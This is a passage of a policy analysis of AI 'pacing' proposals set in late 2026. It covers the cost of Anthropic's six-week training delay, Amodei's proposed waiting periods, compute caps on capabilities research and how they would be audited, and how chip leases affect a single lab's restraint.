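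| Waiting period for every new model | AI research automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they all come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. A lab that delayed only its major models would lose less time.

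Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait gains about four months, and point out that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain "an extra year or two". The gain is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström scathingly compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumed six more generations of Claude before AI reached a critical level, so the waits would delay that point by at most 84 days, and by less if research continued during them. The experiment would still give Anthropic practice in keeping a new model out of its own research, which it would need to do during any longer wait.

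### What a pause costs when the contracts are fixed

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its purchase commitments and leases in the year after September 2026, or about $194 million a day. Over six weeks that comes to $8.1 billion. This is far more than the training delay costs, because most of the chips were never going to be part of the training run, and those that were can do other work. The wasted money is:

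daily payments × share of compute the run would have used × share of that compute left idle

The next table gives the total over 42 days. It counts the whole $70.7 billion as payment for compute, so its figures are slightly too high. Anthropic has not said how much compute the run would use.

| Share of compute reserved for the run | 10% of it left idle | Half left idle | All left idle |
|---|---|---|---|
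| 10% | $81 million | $407 million | $814 million |
| 20% | $163 million | $814 million | $1.6 billion |
| 40% | $325 million | $1.6 billion | $3.3 billion |

The left-hand column is probably closest to the truth. A take-or-pay contract fixes what Anthropic pays but not how it uses the chips. It could run experiments, give existing models more reinforcement learning, or serve customers, which would bring in money during the delay.

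How Anthropic uses these chips also determines how much the delay slows its progress. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have moved its compute to the later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter replied that this would be such an egregious deception that an employee would expose it. Neither had evidence, but Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how it allocated its compute from November to January, as it did for one week in July.

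Delayed revenue may cost more than idle chips. If the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10% from its third-quarter level, a six-week delay would cost nearly $800 million, plus the future business of any customers who left for OpenAI in the meantime. Shareholders did not seem troubled, and Nolan reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But the rise may have had little to do with the delay, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend.

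Anthropic has to keep increasing its revenue to meet its fixed payments, so a long pause in releases would be more dangerous for it than a long pause in training. It can keep selling its current models while training nothing new, but only until a competitor offers something clearly better.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's rules

Pressure for a slowdown had been growing inside the labs since the summer. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, signed it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did not ask the labs to slow down.

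Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed the rules in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for American legislation:

- Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
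- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee.
- A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

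Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks the risk cannot become very small without many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and the most dangerous research, while people kept access to today's applications.

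Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that an established company was asking for rules that would protect it from competition. The objection has some merit. Audits and risk assessments cost a small lab proportionally more than a large one, and Anthropic, which has less compute than OpenAI, might benefit if everyone slowed down while it waited for its data centres to open.

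Other parts of the plan fit the accusation poorly. A company seeking protection would normally want federal law to override stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits if it followed the rules. Amodei rejects both in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The waiting period would also restrict the labs with the strongest models most, because a lab further behind loses less by using an older model. Sacks could be wrong about Amodei's motives and still be right about the plan's effects, which would depend heavily on which companies the law covered.

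### Limiting compute or limiting models

Johnson reported that Amodei was also open to limiting the compute that labs use for AI research, but was more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack adequate safeguards, because a lab could then move faster by making its models safer. Lifland and his colleagues prefer a compute limit for now because an auditor can count GPU-hours much more easily than judge whether a model is safe.

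The group's proposals have become more specific since the summer. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that labs devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and eventually 25% to safety research, which would leave 5% for capabilities research. Labs would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so that any lab passing off capabilities research as safety work would be giving competitors research it had paid for. A stricter version of the proposal requires all compute to serve customers, which amounts to a temporary pause.

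Larsen and Dean's November proposal to cap capabilities research at 15% of compute could delay a lab by about a year. In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of the lab's compute before the cap. Under the cap, the lab needs 64 / 15, or about 4.3, times as much total compute to do the same amount of capabilities research. If its compute grows fourfold each year, it reaches that level in slightly over a year. This simple estimate ignores improvements in algorithms and the growing amount of research that AI does itself.

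To enforce the cap, a lab would log each job's user, chip type and GPU-hours. It would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a lab that reported 15% might be using 21%.

As the AI Futures Project itself described in August, a fixed cap provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but that time would be more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. A waiting period provides more of its extra time later, because it has more effect when each new model greatly speeds up research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges caps to be about as good as waiting periods or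 slightly better, and says that using both would be ideal.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure in November. Labs would agree on limits partly based on pretraining loss, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct token at position i a probability of pᵢ, then over N tokens:

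loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Researchers often quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, instead of the loss itself. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity.

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing the trend for Anthropic's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a lab that had reached its limit could move its chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning and keep making its models more capable. Anthropic could do the same with the chips it has freed until January.

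### Whether scarcity slows the race

A shortage of compute slows every lab somewhat. It limits the size of training runs and the number of experiments, and it makes large models expensive to offer, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5. But the effect on the leading labs was modest in 2026, because they outbid others for the available chips and their compute kept growing quickly.

Scarce compute also gives labs reasons to race. A lab with a better model earns more and can use the money to reserve chips before its competitors do. Labs that have signed multi-year contracts for capacity then need new models to attract the customers who will pay for it. Anthropic's commitments would be much smaller if it had been able to rent whatever it needed month to month.

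Scarcity makes voluntary restraint cheaper for a lab, though, provided it keeps enough customers to use its chips. When customers are waiting, a lab that delays a training run can immediately sell the freed capacity, and a lab that holds back its best model can still use its chips to serve older models. In a glut, the same chips might sit idle while the lab kept paying for them.

A large advantage in compute can also make a pause less risky. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can risk slowing down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can run more automated researchers and regain lost ground. No American lab has as large a lead over the others. OpenAI had only about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so either could fall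 behind if it paused alone.

### Whether leases undo one lab's restraint

Cluster leases make it easier for a competitor to use the compute that a lab frees up by cutting its capabilities research. Suppose a lab with 100 units of compute cuts this research from 64 units to 15. If it uses the other 49 to serve customers, capabilities research on its chips falls by about three-quarters. If it leases them to a competitor that uses them all for capabilities research, the total is still 64. A rule limiting capabilities research to 15% of the compute each lab uses would avoid this, because the two labs could then use only 15 of the 100 units for that research, however they divided the chips.

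Leasing chips to a competitor is more dangerous during a shortage, because the competitor might not be able to find those 49 units anywhere else.

Anthropic's six-week delay does not lead it to return chips to SpaceX, because its leases cannot end that soon and it has good uses for the chips. If Anthropic paused for a year, it might want to stop paying SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, and SpaceX could then use the returned chips to train Grok or rent them to Google.

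The original lease may have reduced capabilities research at SpaceX, since it used some of the company's chips to serve Claude's users. But renting compute to serve customers lets Anthropic keep more of its other chips for research, so the lease may have moved research from one lab to the other without reducing the total much.

Leases also make labs harder to audit. Larsen and Dean list outside compute among the ways a lab could evade their scheme. A lab might, for example, pay another company to generate training data on unmonitored chips. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would ban labs from buying AI-generated data. An auditor would also need the records of every cluster the lab rented, and SpaceX, which owns some of those clusters, might not want a competitor's auditor in its buildings.

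The owner of a leased cluster could in principle help check whether a developer had paused training, since large training runs and ordinary inference usually produce different patterns of power use and network traffic. But SpaceX's account of whether Anthropic had paused would have limited credibility, because SpaceX competes with Anthropic and earns rent from it.
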